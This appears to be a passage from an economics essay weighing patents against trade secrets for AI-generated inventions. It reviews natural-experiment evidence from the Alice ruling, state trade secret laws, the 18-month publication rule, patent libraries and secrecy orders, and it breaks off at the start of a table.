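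Firms also take out many patents they could do without. The firms Mansfield studied patented 84% of their patentable inventions in the five industries where patents mattered, and 66% in the seven where patents seemed to make no difference. This is partly because patents have uses besides stopping imitation. Cohen and colleagues found that chemical firms commonly use patents to block rivals from developing substitutes, and that makers of complex products such as semiconductors often use them to force rivals into negotiations. A patent used in negotiations may never come before a judge, so doubts about its inventor reduce its value less than the model implies. Semiconductor firms might therefore keep patenting inventions whose inventor is in doubt for longer than the solvent firm would.

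Survey results depend on who fills in the form. Many surveys go to R&D managers, who tend to favour secrecy. When Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson surveyed senior in-house lawyers, half named patents as their company's most valuable intellectual property and only 12% named trade secrets. Counting firms can also mislead. Using US Census surveys from 2008 to 2015, Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023) found in *Innovation and Appropriability* that few firms patent but that those firms do most of the R&D. Even in this newer data, firms on average considered patents less important than other forms of intellectual property. Larger firms protected their inventions much more extensively, and differences in the kind of R&D they did could not easily explain this. A large company with an automated laboratory is therefore much more likely than the average firm, which files no patents, to be choosing between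 a patent and a secret.

### How AI changes the comparison

An AI-generated invention can be a trade secret. Sprankling finds nothing in the US statutes that requires a human creator, and IPWatchdog's *Protecting AI-Generated Inventions as Trade Secrets Requires Protecting the Generative AI*, an article by practitioners, reaches the same conclusion. Sprankling adds that excluding AI output would be unworkable, since no office registers trade secrets and nobody could tell from the information whether a person or a machine had produced it. A company that runs its own AI system would own the resulting secrets. If it used a public system, he thinks the secret should normally belong to the user.

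A firm may find it harder to show that AI output is not "readily ascertainable" if courts come to judge this by what AI can do. Sprankling suggests that having used a proprietary system or an unusually complex prompt would help. IPWatchdog recommends guarding the AI system as well as the invention, because a rival that can lawfully copy the system may be able to generate the invention again. The solvent firm would be fairly well protected, since a rival would need the results from the firm's robotic laboratory as well as a similar model.

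If a court ruled against the firm, it would mainly lose protection against insiders. In the US trade secret cases that Hall and colleagues cite, owners mostly accused former employees and business partners. Automation may reduce the risk from insiders because fewer people need to know the secret. The bakery that makes Thomas's English Muffins reportedly divides its recipe so that only seven employees know every step. A largely automated laboratory could restrict access more tightly.

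But AI will probably also make secrets easier to discover without an insider's help. Sprankling thinks that an advanced system might work out the Coca-Cola formula, for example. The law on such methods is unsettled. In *Compulife v. Newman*, competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days from an insurance data company's public website. The appeals court held that this could amount to improper means even though anyone could look up a single quote. Sprankling expects courts to be more tolerant of an AI system that pieces a secret together from many public sources. If he is right, more of these discoveries will be lawful and firms will lose secrets at a higher rate.

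Rivals with similar AI systems may also make the same discovery independently. If AI raised the loss rate of the solvent process from 0.1 to 0.3, the value of the secret would fall from 0.50 to 0.25, slightly below the 0.26 value of a doubtful patent, and the firm would go back to filing. Something similar may have happened in nineteenth-century chemistry, when the periodic table made products easier to reverse engineer and chemical patenting increased. However, according to *Secrecy and Patents*, the table also made chemicals easier to describe in a patent, so weaker secrecy may not have caused the increase.

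A rival that rediscovers a secret might also patent it. Hall and colleagues discuss a model by Klaus Kultti, Tuomas Takalo and Juuso Toikka in which two firms may reach the same invention at once. Each firm must then either patent the invention or let the other do so, so it files even if a patent protects somewhat less well than a secret, provided patents remain reasonably strong. The human-inventor rule weakens this incentive, because a rival whose AI system made the same discovery cannot validly patent it either. The solvent firm still faces some risk, since an unscrupulous competitor might falsely name a chemist as the inventor. It could protect itself by publishing just enough to prevent anyone else from getting a patent. Hall and colleagues note that firms can restrict or disguise what they reveal in such publications, so the public may not learn much from them.

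AI might also make secrets easier to sell. The owner of an unpatented invention usually has to describe it to a buyer, who may then use it without paying. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose that AI agents for the two sides inspect the invention and bargain inside secure hardware, which deletes everything if they fail to agree. Patents would then lose one advantage over secrecy, because owners could safely show buyers an unpatented invention too. The proposal rests on a theoretical model, and even there protection is complete only up to a certain value, above which breaking into the hardware becomes worthwhile.

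AI also threatens the value of patents. Quinn (2026), in *AI and Drug Patents*, discusses "super-fast followers", competitors that can quickly analyse a published invention and file patents on related drug candidates. In *The Patent Disclosure Trap* (2026), Quinn warns that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery. Neither danger depends on who invented the original drug. Suppose that competitors with AI could design around the solvent patent after 5 years, instead of the patent remaining useful for 20. Even if its inventorship were secure, the patent would be worth only 0.31. The firm would prefer a secret worth 0.50, so changing the inventor rule would not lead it to disclose the process.

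If AI shortened the patent's life and tripled the secret's loss rate, the secure patent would be worth 0.31, the secret 0.25 and the doubtful patent 0.12. The firm would again choose a patent only if it had a human inventor to name.

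## What firms did when patent or secrecy law changed

Changes in the law are better evidence of how firms act without reliable patents than surveys or models are, because some changes affected only certain firms or inventions. Economists call this a natural experiment, and they estimate the effect of the change by comparing the affected group with the unaffected one. There seems to be no such study of the rule that an inventor must be human. The closest precedent is *Alice v. CLS Bank*, a 2014 decision in which the US Supreme Court took patent protection away from many software and business-method inventions.

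### The Alice decision

Alice Corporation owned patents on a way of settling financial trades in which a third party uses a computer to make sure both sides can pay. US courts don't allow patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena or abstract ideas. The Supreme Court held that Alice's scheme was an abstract idea and that running a known idea on a computer doesn't make it patentable. Under the Court's two-step test, an examiner or judge decides whether a claim covers an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds enough to turn the idea into an invention. The Court didn't define "abstract" or explain how much a claim must add.

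The Alice ruling was hard to predict. Ten appeals court judges had split five to five on some of the claims, so firms had little reason to change their plans in advance. Patent examiners then applied the ruling widely. *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues, 2024) reports that examiners cited it in rejecting 42% of the 2013 applications on data processing for finance. In 2015–2017, yearly applications in that field averaged 52% below their 2013 level. In network security, where examiners cited Alice against only 4% of the 2013 applications, filings rose by 40%.

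### Patents, research and confidentiality after Alice

The Alice ruling was vague, so it was hard to tell which existing patents it had weakened. Acikalin and colleagues trained a language model called Longformer on the descriptions of 23,734 applications that examiners had rejected under Alice, along with others they had granted. The best version classified 80% of a separate test set correctly, compared with 67% for a model that always predicted "granted".

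The economists then scored 642,678 patents from the two decades before the ruling, all in categories where examiners had since rejected applications under Alice. The model rated 111,420 of them (17%) as likely to lose protection if challenged in court.

The ruling prevented an estimated 3,237 or more new patents a year in the 20 technical areas it affected most, or about a tenth of the 2013 total in those areas. This estimate adds up the declines across the higher scores. Patents with scores above 0.9, the most vulnerable kind, fell from about 8% of grants in these areas in 2011–2013 to 3% of the 2017 grants that firms had applied for after the ruling.

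Firms may still have filed some of these missing patents in a different form. A lawyer who rewrites a software application in more technical language to get it past the examiner probably also lowers its score. The economists found a similar decline in applications and concluded that firms couldn't easily get around the ruling by resubmitting the same patents with minor changes. More thorough redrafting could still account for part of the fall.

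They also followed 1,020 public companies with affected patents, and 2,382 competitors, from 2011 to 2017. A company's exposure depended on the value and scores of its patents and on its sales. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. "Small" companies have fewer assets than the median company in their product market.

| Outcome | Small companies | Large companies |
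|---|---|---|
| Patent applications, relative to sales | Down 68% | Down 51% |
| R&D spending, relative to sales | Up 93% | No significant change |
| Mentions of non-disclosure agreements | Up 45.6% | No significant change |
| Operating margin | Down 30.9 percentage points | No significant change |
| Sales growth | No significant change | Up 1.2 percentage points |

Neither group cut its R&D. This is evidence that firms won't abandon inventions they can't patent, at least in software, where launching a product costs far less than launching a drug. The size of the increase at small companies is uncertain. It is 93% if patents are weighted by stock-market value, but 56% if they are weighted by citations. Acikalin and colleagues think these companies were trying to replace the advantage they had lost.

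To measure secrecy, the economists counted the paragraphs in annual reports that mention non-disclosure agreements. The 45.6% increase is large, but at least half of the reports in the sample contained no such mention, before or after the ruling. When exposure is measured by citations, the paper's coefficients imply an increase about half as large.

Even the larger figure would be weak evidence that firms hid inventions they would otherwise have patented. Small companies were expanding their research, and a company that does so will usually ask more people to sign confidentiality agreements. The reports don't show what the agreements covered. They also come only from public companies, which owned fewer than half of the vulnerable patents.

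The Defend Trade Secrets Act, which became law in May 2016, may also explain part of the increase. It let owners bring trade secret cases under federal law as well as state law. *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?* (Hussinger, 2026) examines the annual reports of 7,590 companies from 2011 to 2023. After the Act, mentions of trade secrets increased more in industries where they had already been common. Companies that had never mentioned trade secrets also began to do so, especially in research-intensive manufacturing.

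If small software companies relied on secrecy more than other firms did, the 2016 Act may have affected them more, in which case the Alice study's estimate of the ruling's effect would include some of the Act's effect. Hussinger also found no significant change in patent applications after the Act, so companies can evidently tell investors more about their trade secrets without patenting less.

The small companies don't seem to have hidden their inventions well. After the Alice decision, competitors' products became more similar to theirs, and more venture-backed start-ups entered their markets. Large companies spent less on buying firms with patents, perhaps because they could now copy the technology for free. Many of these inventions were probably visible in the product, so losing patent protection exposed them to imitation.

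Large companies also patented much less, but their reports show no sign of a move to secrecy. They may already have required confidentiality agreements from everyone. They may also have kept selling the same products without patents, helped by a fall in patent lawsuits against them. The study can't distinguish these explanations, which matters because large companies do most R&D and are the most likely to own an automated laboratory.

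### Trade secret claims in patent lawsuits

In 2010, four years before Alice, the Supreme Court began to narrow what could be patented, and commentators predicted that inventors would turn to secrecy. In *From Patents to Secrets*, Risch (2022) used court records to test this prediction, counting how often companies that sued over a patent also accused the defendant of taking a trade secret.

His method, a triple-difference analysis, compares changes over time between different kinds of patents and different kinds of plaintiffs. If lawyers had grown keener on trade secret claims and brought more of them in every type of case, plaintiffs that the rulings barely affected would show the same increase. Subtracting that increase would leave only the part due to the rulings. This matters because trade secret litigation has grown for other reasons too. Steptoe's *Trade secret litigation shows no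 signs of slowing* (2026) reports a record of more than 1,500 new federal cases in 2025, and lists AI tools and employees' greater mobility among the causes.

After the law changed, companies that sold products or services and held software patents became 50% more likely to include a trade secret claim in their patent cases. Other plaintiffs did not become more likely to do so. The 50% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% of cases to 15%, or from 2% to 3%.

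This is better evidence of substitution than the annual reports, because the increase appeared only among the companies that the rulings affected most. But every plaintiff in the data still had a patent to sue over, so the study leaves out any company that had given up patents for secrecy altogether and could understate the shift. It could also exaggerate the shift, because a lawyer suing over a weakened patent has good reason to add a trade secret claim even if the client hasn't changed how it protects its inventions.

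Company lawyers describe a shift toward secrecy. Managing IP's *Alice five years on trade secrets are still popular alternative to patents* reports that many companies were "turning straight to trade secrets" when it was unclear whether they could patent an invention. *Hedging your bets using patents and trade secrets to protect software inventions*, from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, instead advises companies to maintain both patent applications and trade secrets, possibly for the same invention. A company can protect the same invention both ways only until the patent office publishes the application, so it eventually has to choose.

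### When states strengthened trade secret law

Other laws have made secrets more secure without changing patent law. In the model of the solvent firm, this lowers the loss rate and makes a secret more valuable, so some firms should switch from patents to secrecy. This prediction can be tested in the US, where every state except New York and North Carolina adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law published in 1979, between 1981 and 2018.

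The Uniform Trade Secrets Act changed the law more in some states than in others. In Virginia, for example, information could now count as a trade secret even if its owner didn't use it or plan to, and the multiplier for punitive damages rose from 0.5 to 2. The economist Ivan Png scored each state's protection from 0 to 1, and adopting the Act raised a state's score by 0.42 on average. States adopted it in different years, often for reasons that had little to do with innovation, so economists can compare patenting in states that had changed their law with patenting in states that hadn't.

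Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, used the wording of the claims in about 1.45 million patents to separate those that covered a process from those that covered only a product. They expected a change in the law to affect processes more, since outsiders can rarely see how a factory makes something and a patent owner can rarely catch a rival copying the process.

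The results fit that prediction. A one-point rise in the index reduced process patents by 11.9% and product patents by 1.4%, though the product decline was too small to distinguish from zero. A state with the average rise of 0.42 would have about 5% fewer process patents. A different statistical method gave larger declines for both, but process patents still fell about three times as much as product patents.

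The change also varied by technology. In chemicals, drugs and materials, where a firm tends to protect an invention with either a patent or secrecy, the share of patents covering a process fell by 2.7%. Ganglmair and Reimers found almost no change in fields such as telecommunications and semiconductors, where firms often combine the two. Small firms and individual inventors responded more than large firms, perhaps because one state is a small part of a large firm's market. The solvent process is therefore the kind of invention that these laws pushed towards secrecy, although a large chemical company might have responded less than a small one.

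Png's own study, *Secrecy and Patents*, reported a much larger headline figure. It followed 793 companies and accounted for where each did its research. One year after the average increase in trade secret protection, companies applied for 38.6% fewer patents. The effect shrank each year, and after five years it was about 6% and no longer statistically significant. Png's explanation is that firms quickly switch inventions already in development from patents to secrecy, but stronger protection then makes more products worth launching, which leads to new patents.

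The 38.6% figure depends heavily on the method. States might have strengthened trade secret law for reasons that also affected patenting, such as the decline of a local industry. Png adjusted for this using the timing of three other uniform laws, including one on the legal definition of death. States tended to adopt such laws around the same time as the trade secrets act, but the definition of death has no obvious effect on inventors. Without the adjustment, the fall was only 6.9% and not statistically significant. The adjustment also gives more weight to states such as Illinois, which adopted the laws close together, than to California. A decline of a few per cent, concentrated in processes, is a safer conclusion than a drop of more than a third.

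When patents fall, firms may be keeping more inventions secret, or they may be inventing less. In *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay found that innovation, measured by inventors' patents, was harmed by a legal doctrine that lets employers stop staff from taking jobs in which they would "inevitably disclose" trade secrets. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act may have had the opposite effect on research, since earlier work by Png linked it to higher R&D spending. In that case, some of the missing process patents probably represent inventions that firms kept secret, but nobody can count those directly.

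Counting patents can also understate a shift toward secrecy, because a firm may keep filing but disclose less. A chemical firm, for instance, might claim a new compound but drop the claims on how to make it. In a doctoral thesis on the same state laws, Angenendt predicted that stronger trade-secret protection would reduce the number of claims more often than the number of patents, and found declines in both.

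Outsiders seem to have found firms harder to assess once the law protected secrecy better. Arroyabe, Grimpe and Hussinger (2025) studied takeovers under the same laws in *Safeguarding Secrets, Shaping Acquisitions*. Stronger protection widened the gap between what a company knew about itself and what potential buyers knew, especially if the buyers were foreign or far away. Both foreign and domestic buyers became more likely to acquire a company in stages, which would let them learn more before committing fully.

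There is also evidence that inventors moved from secrecy to patents. After the periodic table appeared in the nineteenth century, chemical patenting rose relative to patenting of manufacturing machinery, which had always been fairly easy to inspect. Petra Moser compared the two and concluded that inventors were responding to weaker secrecy. Because the table also made chemicals easier to patent, her study is less clear evidence than the state laws of how much firms respond to the security of their secrets.

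### How far the evidence applies to AI-generated inventions

In all these cases, at least some firms seem to have moved between patents and secrecy when the law or technology changed the value of either. Owners of AI-generated inventions would probably do the same if they truly couldn't get patents. But Alice and the human-inventor rule exclude inventions in very different ways.

Alice excludes inventions by subject matter, which an examiner can see from the application. An applicant seeking a patent on a method of settling trades can't avoid that rule by signing an oath about who invented it. The human-inventor rule depends on where the idea came from, which the application needn't reveal. An application would describe a solvent process the same way whether a chemist or an AI system thought of it, so the firm can also name a human as the inventor.

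The two rules also affect firms at different stages. After Alice, many applicants paid for an application and were rejected. A firm that names a person whose inventorship is doubtful will usually receive its patent, and will lose it only if a competitor successfully challenges it. For both reasons, the human-inventor rule should reduce patenting less than Alice did.

However, the evidence from Alice may understate how many unpatentable inventions become secrets. Customers can see many business methods by using them, as bidders do with a new auction format, and Ganglmair and Reimers left patents on such methods out of their analysis for this reason. The catalyst in a solvent plant is much easier to hide, so among owners who go without a patent, a chemical firm is more likely to choose secrecy than the typical software company was.

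Secrecy is riskier under the human-inventor rule than it was after Alice, because a rival whose own chemists later conceive the solvent process can apply for a valid patent on it. After Alice, a firm with an unpatentable business method knew that its rivals couldn't patent the method either.

In a rough calculation, the number of inventions pushed into secrecy depends heavily on how often firms name a human inventor. Suppose firms have 1,000 AI-generated inventions that they would patent if the law allowed it. The share of the most vulnerable patents fell by about 60% after Alice, so a similar response would leave 600 of these inventions without an application. If firms then named a human inventor for three-quarters of those 600 and filed after all, and kept half of the remaining 150 secret, the rule would push 75 of the original 1,000 into secrecy. If they named a human for only a quarter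 of the 600 and still kept half of the rest secret, the number would be 225.

Only the 60% figure comes from data, and it covers software and business methods. The other figures are guesses, and the share of firms willing to name a human inventor could change quickly. If a court struck down a valuable drug patent because an AI system had conceived the molecule, naming a chemist as the inventor would offer much less protection, and firms might respond as they did to the Alice decision.

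## Whether publishing patents spreads knowledge

If the human-inventor rule pushes some inventions into secrecy, other people lose whatever they would have learned from the patents. Economists find this loss hard to measure because nobody can observe the same invention both published and hidden. Their best evidence comes from events that changed access to inventions but not the inventions themselves. A 1999 law made American patent applications public sooner, a network of new libraries brought patents closer to readers, and government secrecy orders hid some inventions for years.

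### A law that sped up publication

The American Inventors Protection Act created the USPTO's 18-month rule, which covers applications filed since late November 2000. Before then, the office published an invention only when it granted the patent, so it never published failed applications. In 2000, a grant took about three and a half years on average. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose the change because they thought early publication would harm inventors and slow invention.

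In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) estimate that the Act brought publication forward by about a year and a half. To see what difference this made, they compared pairs of patents on the same invention, one American and one European. The European Patent Office already published applications after 18 months, so the Act changed the publication date of only the American patent in each pair. In the working-paper version (2022), they describe a sample of 316,563 American patents from applications filed between 1998 and 2003.

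Hegde and colleagues then counted how often later patents cited each one, which economists commonly treat as a sign that later inventors built on the earlier work. Relative to their European twins, American patents filed under the new rule received 5.7% more citations in the first five years after publication and 14.7% more in the first ten. They received fewer in the first three years, which Hegde and colleagues attribute to the fact that, before the Act, the count started at grant, when a patent usually attracts a burst of citations. Citations also arrived 25–29% sooner after filing, though part of this is automatic because people can't cite a patent until they can see it.

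Inventors also seem to have repeated each other's work less. After the Act, very similar patents became less alike and more distantly related patents became more alike, as would happen if close rivals steered away from each other's inventions and more distant inventors borrowed from them. Listed companies in fields where patents had been slowest to appear gained the most from earlier publication. A company with one standard deviation more exposure to the change, equal to about 16 months of faster publication, increased its R&D spending by 4%.

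The main weakness of the design is that the European twin was public anyway. An American engineer could already read about the invention at 18 months by searching European records. Hegde and colleagues argue that their figures therefore understate the value of publication, and they found larger effects when they used Japanese twins, which most American engineers couldn't read. That is plausible, but they measured the benefit of making an already public description easier to find, whereas the owner of a trade secret publishes no description at all.

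### Duplicated claims and who benefits

Congress had hoped the Act would stop researchers from wasting effort on problems others had already solved. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested this by counting rejections. Patent examiners reject a new claim if an earlier patent already contains the invention or makes it obvious, and they cite that patent as the reason. If early publication warns researchers off solved problems, examiners should cite patents published early in fewer rejections.

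The researchers compared 17,382 patents, none with a foreign counterpart, filed in the month before or the month after the Act took effect. US examiners rejected about 10–13% fewer claims on the basis of the later patents than on the basis of the earlier ones, and European examiners about 5–10% fewer. Patents whose applicants opted out of the 18-month rule showed no such fall when matched with similar older patents, which suggests that publication itself caused the difference.

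The number of rejected claims can fall without any fall in duplicated research, because a lawyer who spots a rival's application can narrow the claims while the laboratory carries on as before. Lück and colleagues allow for this in their most cautious estimate of the benefits. The number might also have fallen because examiners began citing the published application instead of the patent granted from it. To rule this out, the researchers calculated what share of European examiners' citations to each patent were grounds for rejection. That share also fell, by 2.7–5 percentage points.

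Earlier publication helped some readers more than others. Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, also compared patents filed on either side of the Act's starting date, and estimated that publishing a year sooner brought 12% more citations. Distant inventors didn't catch up with local ones in citing these patents, and the share of citations from closely related technologies rose slightly. Citations in patents handled by specialist attorney firms grew twice as much as those in other patents.

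So the extra information mainly reached people who already knew the field or could pay someone to search it. The result for attorney firms also shows why these data are hard to interpret. A good attorney finds and cites more earlier patents, but the inventor may never have read them.

### Whether publication encourages research

Publication shows a firm what its rivals are doing but also reveals its own work to them, so it could either raise or lower research spending. Hegde and colleagues found a 4% increase, but *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, a doctoral thesis (Valentine, 2019), reports that firms put less into R&D after the Act. Lück and colleagues found no drop in either R&D spending or patenting.

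A later study by Jinhwan Kim and Valentine, summarised by Hegde and colleagues, may explain part of the disagreement. Kim and Valentine compared how long each firm's patents had stayed hidden before the Act with how long its rivals' patents had. They found that the Act increased R&D at firms that stood to learn more than they gave away. Opponents of the Act worried most about small inventors. A company with one valuable invention and nobody to monitor its rivals' patents could well lose more than it gains, even if early publication helps the average firm.

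If a firm does more research because it can keep the results secret, the additional inventions offset some of what the public loses from reduced disclosure. The evidence on R&D is too mixed to say how much.

### Patent libraries

Before the internet, people usually had to travel to Washington or to one of a few specialised libraries to read the full text of a patent. In 1975 there were 20 such libraries, mostly in the Midwest and the East. The USPTO then set out to have at least one in every state and reached that goal in 1997.

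*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compares the areas around 45 new patent libraries with the areas around 267 libraries in the same states that held government documents but no patent collection. After a patent library opened, patenting within 15 miles rose by 8–20% relative to the comparison areas. The paper's preferred estimate is 18%, or about 3.2 extra patents a year for every 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker more than 50 miles away, which is further than most people would drive to look something up.

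The extra patents mostly contained technical words that were new to the area but already familiar in patents from elsewhere, which is consistent with local inventors learning from the collection. The gains were largest in chemistry, where earlier surveys had found patents especially informative.

Libraries had to apply for a patent collection, so a librarian might have applied because local industry was about to grow rapidly. Furman and colleagues can't exclude this, but libraries don't seem to have joined in order of their areas' prospects for innovation. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, had patent libraries before San Francisco did, and some librarians said part of the appeal was the annual training in Washington. A library might also increase patenting without increasing invention, by making it easier to check whether an idea is new. The spread of unfamiliar technical words suggests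 that the libraries did more than make this checking easier.

In an earlier version of the study, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018) report that the libraries' advantage disappeared after the internet arrived. This is what we would expect if access caused the advantage, because everyone could now read patents at home. It also means that the 18% figure is weak evidence of how much an inventor today, who can search every patent online, would lose if one more invention stayed secret.

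*Early disclosure law reduces duplication in the US and European patent systems* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2019 draft) found that early disclosure reduced duplicated claims most in computing and communications, and less in chemistry and drugs. Perhaps engineers in crowded fields such as telecommunications use patents mainly to see which ideas are taken, while chemists use them to learn how to make things. If so, secrecy would cause more duplicated work in computing, while in chemistry it would do more to keep researchers from learning methods.

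### Wartime secrecy orders

Secrecy orders resemble trade secrecy more closely than a year-and-a-half delay in publication does, because they stop outsiders from learning about the invention. From July 1940 the USPTO could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. It issued more than 11,000 such orders during the Second World War, on about one in 25 applications, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An applicant received no patent while the order was in force and risked two years in prison for revealing the invention.

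In November 1945 the patent office lifted most of the remaining secrecy orders at once, so an invention filed in 1940 could have stayed hidden for five years, and one filed in the spring of 1945 for only a few months. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured the gap between secret patents and others of the same type and year, and looked at how that gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. A simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would mislead because officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy.

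Among inventors who weren't doing research for the war effort, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to attract a later citation than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. For the government's research contractors, who could get permission to share inventions with military suppliers, the length of secrecy made no detectable difference. The gap appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that the original ideas were not permanently forgotten.

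Firms that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. Most of it came from small firms and from firms without government research contracts. Secrecy also seems to have kept some products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest US chemical manufacturer, for chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they were as common as the terms from other patents.

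The secrecy orders worked as the government intended. Gross tracked 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. The stems from secret patents became more common than the others in other patents and in Google's scanned books only from 1945, when the orders ended. For the argument about AI-generated inventions, this shows that enforced secrecy can keep an invention almost invisible in the published record for years.

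Gross can't tell whether the firms that left a field stopped inventing there or only stopped patenting. He leans towards the view that they invented less, because small firms reacted most and he would expect large firms to switch to trade secrets more readily. The orders also stopped owners from selling or licensing their inventions freely, so some firms may have left a field because they couldn't make money in it. That reason wouldn't apply to a firm that chose secrecy because it was more profitable.

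### Secrecy orders since 1951

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 continued the system in peacetime, on a much smaller scale. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders the government later lifted. Other inventors can't cite a patent that is still secret, so the researchers counted citations to the older patents that the secret inventions built on.

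Suppose that two radar patents from 1980 have each received three citations by 1986. That year, one new invention cites the first patent and another cites the second. The government orders one of the new inventions into secrecy, and the USPTO publishes the other. If publication helps other inventors, more of them will extend the published line of work, and the older patent behind it will start to collect more citations than the older patent behind the secret invention.

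The researchers matched 505 older patents that led to inventions kept under secrecy orders for at least three years with 1,244 that led to published inventions. Those that led to a secret invention received about 40% fewer citations while the order was in force, and they had not caught up five years after it ended. Secrecy orders of less than a year had no measurable effect, as expected, because the USPTO at the time would not have published the patent that quickly anyway.

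The headline estimate is 40%, but other methods give smaller figures. A statistical model better suited to citation counts gives a fall of 29%. The researchers also counted later patents with similar wording instead of citations, and those results imply a fall of about a quarter. A loss of between a quarter and two-fifths seems a fair summary.

The fall was larger among firms that were not defence contractors, which suggests that secrecy reduced invention. If the fall had come from rival firms that kept inventing but stopped filing patents, either by choice or because they received secrecy orders of their own, it should have been greatest among defence contractors.

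Secrecy greatly reduced citations from organisations more than 500 kilometres from the older patent's owner, but made no clear difference to citations from closer organisations. De Rassenfosse and colleagues think that people nearby pick up much of the knowledge in other ways, for example by working on similar problems, and that distant inventors depend more on the written description.

Besides blocking the patent, however, a secrecy order stops the inventor from giving conference talks, publishing papers or showing the product to customers. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the missing patent from the effect of these other restrictions, and that their results may not carry over to firms that choose secrecy. A trade secret would probably leak faster, since the owner can sell the product and employees can change jobs. But the secrecy orders lasted about four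 years on average, while a well-kept trade secret can last for decades.

### Whether anyone learns from patents

Many legal scholars doubt that people learn much from patents, so they would not expect secrecy to do so much harm. Hegde and colleagues quote Benjamin Roin, who wrote in 2005 that patent disclosures "play an insignificant role in promoting R&D spillovers". Mark Lemley, who expects applicants to lie about who made AI-generated inventions, is another well-known sceptic.

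They argue first that patent lawyers try to claim as much as possible while revealing as little as possible, in language that few engineers like to read. The enablement requirement only partly limits this, because applicants don't have to explain why an invention works. The solvent firm could satisfy the requirement by giving the catalyst's composition, the temperature and the pressure. Another chemist could then repeat the process without knowing which related catalysts might work better.

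Some engineers avoid reading patents because a US court can order a company to pay higher damages if it infringed a patent knowingly. Engineers can often learn about a technology from journals, conferences or the product itself instead. Firms may also prefer to patent what a rival could work out by taking the product apart, and keep the rest secret. In that case, patents mainly disclose what people would have found out anyway.

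Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor, replied to the sceptics by asking researchers about their use of patents. Gross notes that inventors in some fields, including nanotechnology, told Ouellette in 2012 that they use patents for background knowledge. A further survey in 2017 also suggested that inventors value patents for technical information. According to Baruffaldi and Simeth, her respondents complained that patents appear too late to show the state of the art. People who answer surveys about patents may be more likely than their colleagues to read them, but these surveys do show that some researchers learn from patents.

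Both sides can be partly right. A rival can learn something valuable from a patent that explains its invention poorly, such as that a cheaper route to a solvent exists and uses a certain family of catalysts. Knowing that a solution exists, and roughly what it involves, can save a research team a lot of time even if the patent leaves out details.

The sceptics' argument about readers may also be weakening. AI systems can now search and summarise all the patents in a field, including their legal prose, with little effort. Quinn warns drug companies about "super-fast followers", competitors who do this. If patents were of limited use mainly because nobody had time to read them, readers can now learn more from each published patent than they could when these studies were done.

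### How far to trust citations

Most of the evidence relies on citations, which are an imperfect record of learning. In the 1940s, patent examiners added most citations, often to earlier work the inventor had not seen. Gross therefore treats a citation as evidence that two inventions are closely related, not that one inventor learned from the other.

In studies of the American Inventors Protection Act, citations could rise even if no researcher learned anything new, because earlier publication by the USPTO also makes applications easier for examiners and attorneys to find. This may explain part of the 14.7% increase.

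Better searching can't explain the other results so easily. Examiners who find more of the earlier patents ought to reject more claims as duplicates, but Lück and colleagues found fewer rejections. Patenting rose around the new libraries, although the examiners were in Washington and could already see every patent. The secrecy-order study found fewer follow-on inventions even when it compared the wording of patents instead of citations. Each study has flaws, but the flaws are different, so it would be a coincidence if they all led to the same mistaken conclusion.

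The third premise of the secrecy argument, that the patents would have disclosed useful information, therefore holds up fairly well. The results are hard to reconcile with Roin's word "insignificant". The benefit is uneven, though, and probably modest for most patents.

### What secrecy costs, and who pays

By the earlier estimate, the human-inventor rule might push into secrecy between 75 and 225 of every 1,000 AI-generated inventions that firms would otherwise patent. If each secret invention lost 40% of its follow-on inventions, the 1,000 together would lose roughly 3–9% of theirs. If each lost 25%, the total loss would be about 2–6%.

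The inventions that firms keep secret may be more important than average. When the US began publishing patent applications after 18 months, only about 7% of US applicants opted out, but Lück and colleagues think they did so for particularly important inventions. A few companies went further to avoid early publication. Nintendo, for example, filed 29 of its 33 applications from the study period on the day before the rule took effect. If owners of AI-generated inventions are similarly selective, they will keep secret the inventions that others would most want to build on.

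How much the public loses from secrecy also depends on the kind of invention. The human-inventor rule is most likely to push manufacturing processes into secrecy, and the sceptics' point that patents merely repeat what people could learn elsewhere is weaker for these. With the solvent process, for example, the patent might be the only way an outsider would ever learn about the catalyst.

Those outsiders would mainly be other specialists. A chemical company in the same region may hear rumours from suppliers or hire someone who worked at the plant. A company on another continent is less likely to, and may spend two years and a large budget rediscovering the catalyst. University chemists who might have adapted the catalyst to another reaction would also lose out, without knowing it. People without technical training would lose little directly, since few read patents and those who do need help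 understanding them.

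## What patent filings reveal about AI-driven research

A patent on an AI-generated invention can teach chemists a good deal of chemistry. The fourth premise of the secrecy argument, that the patent would also have shown gains in what AI can do, is much harder to defend because patents contain very little about how the inventions were found.

### A patent on an AI-designed compound

Suppose a drug company asks an AI system for a gout treatment. The system picks an enzyme to block, designs several thousand molecules and has a robotic laboratory make and test sixty of them. One works well in mice. The company files for a US patent, naming its head of chemistry as the inventor, and eighteen months later anyone can read the application.

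| What a reader might want to know | What the application contains |
|---|---|
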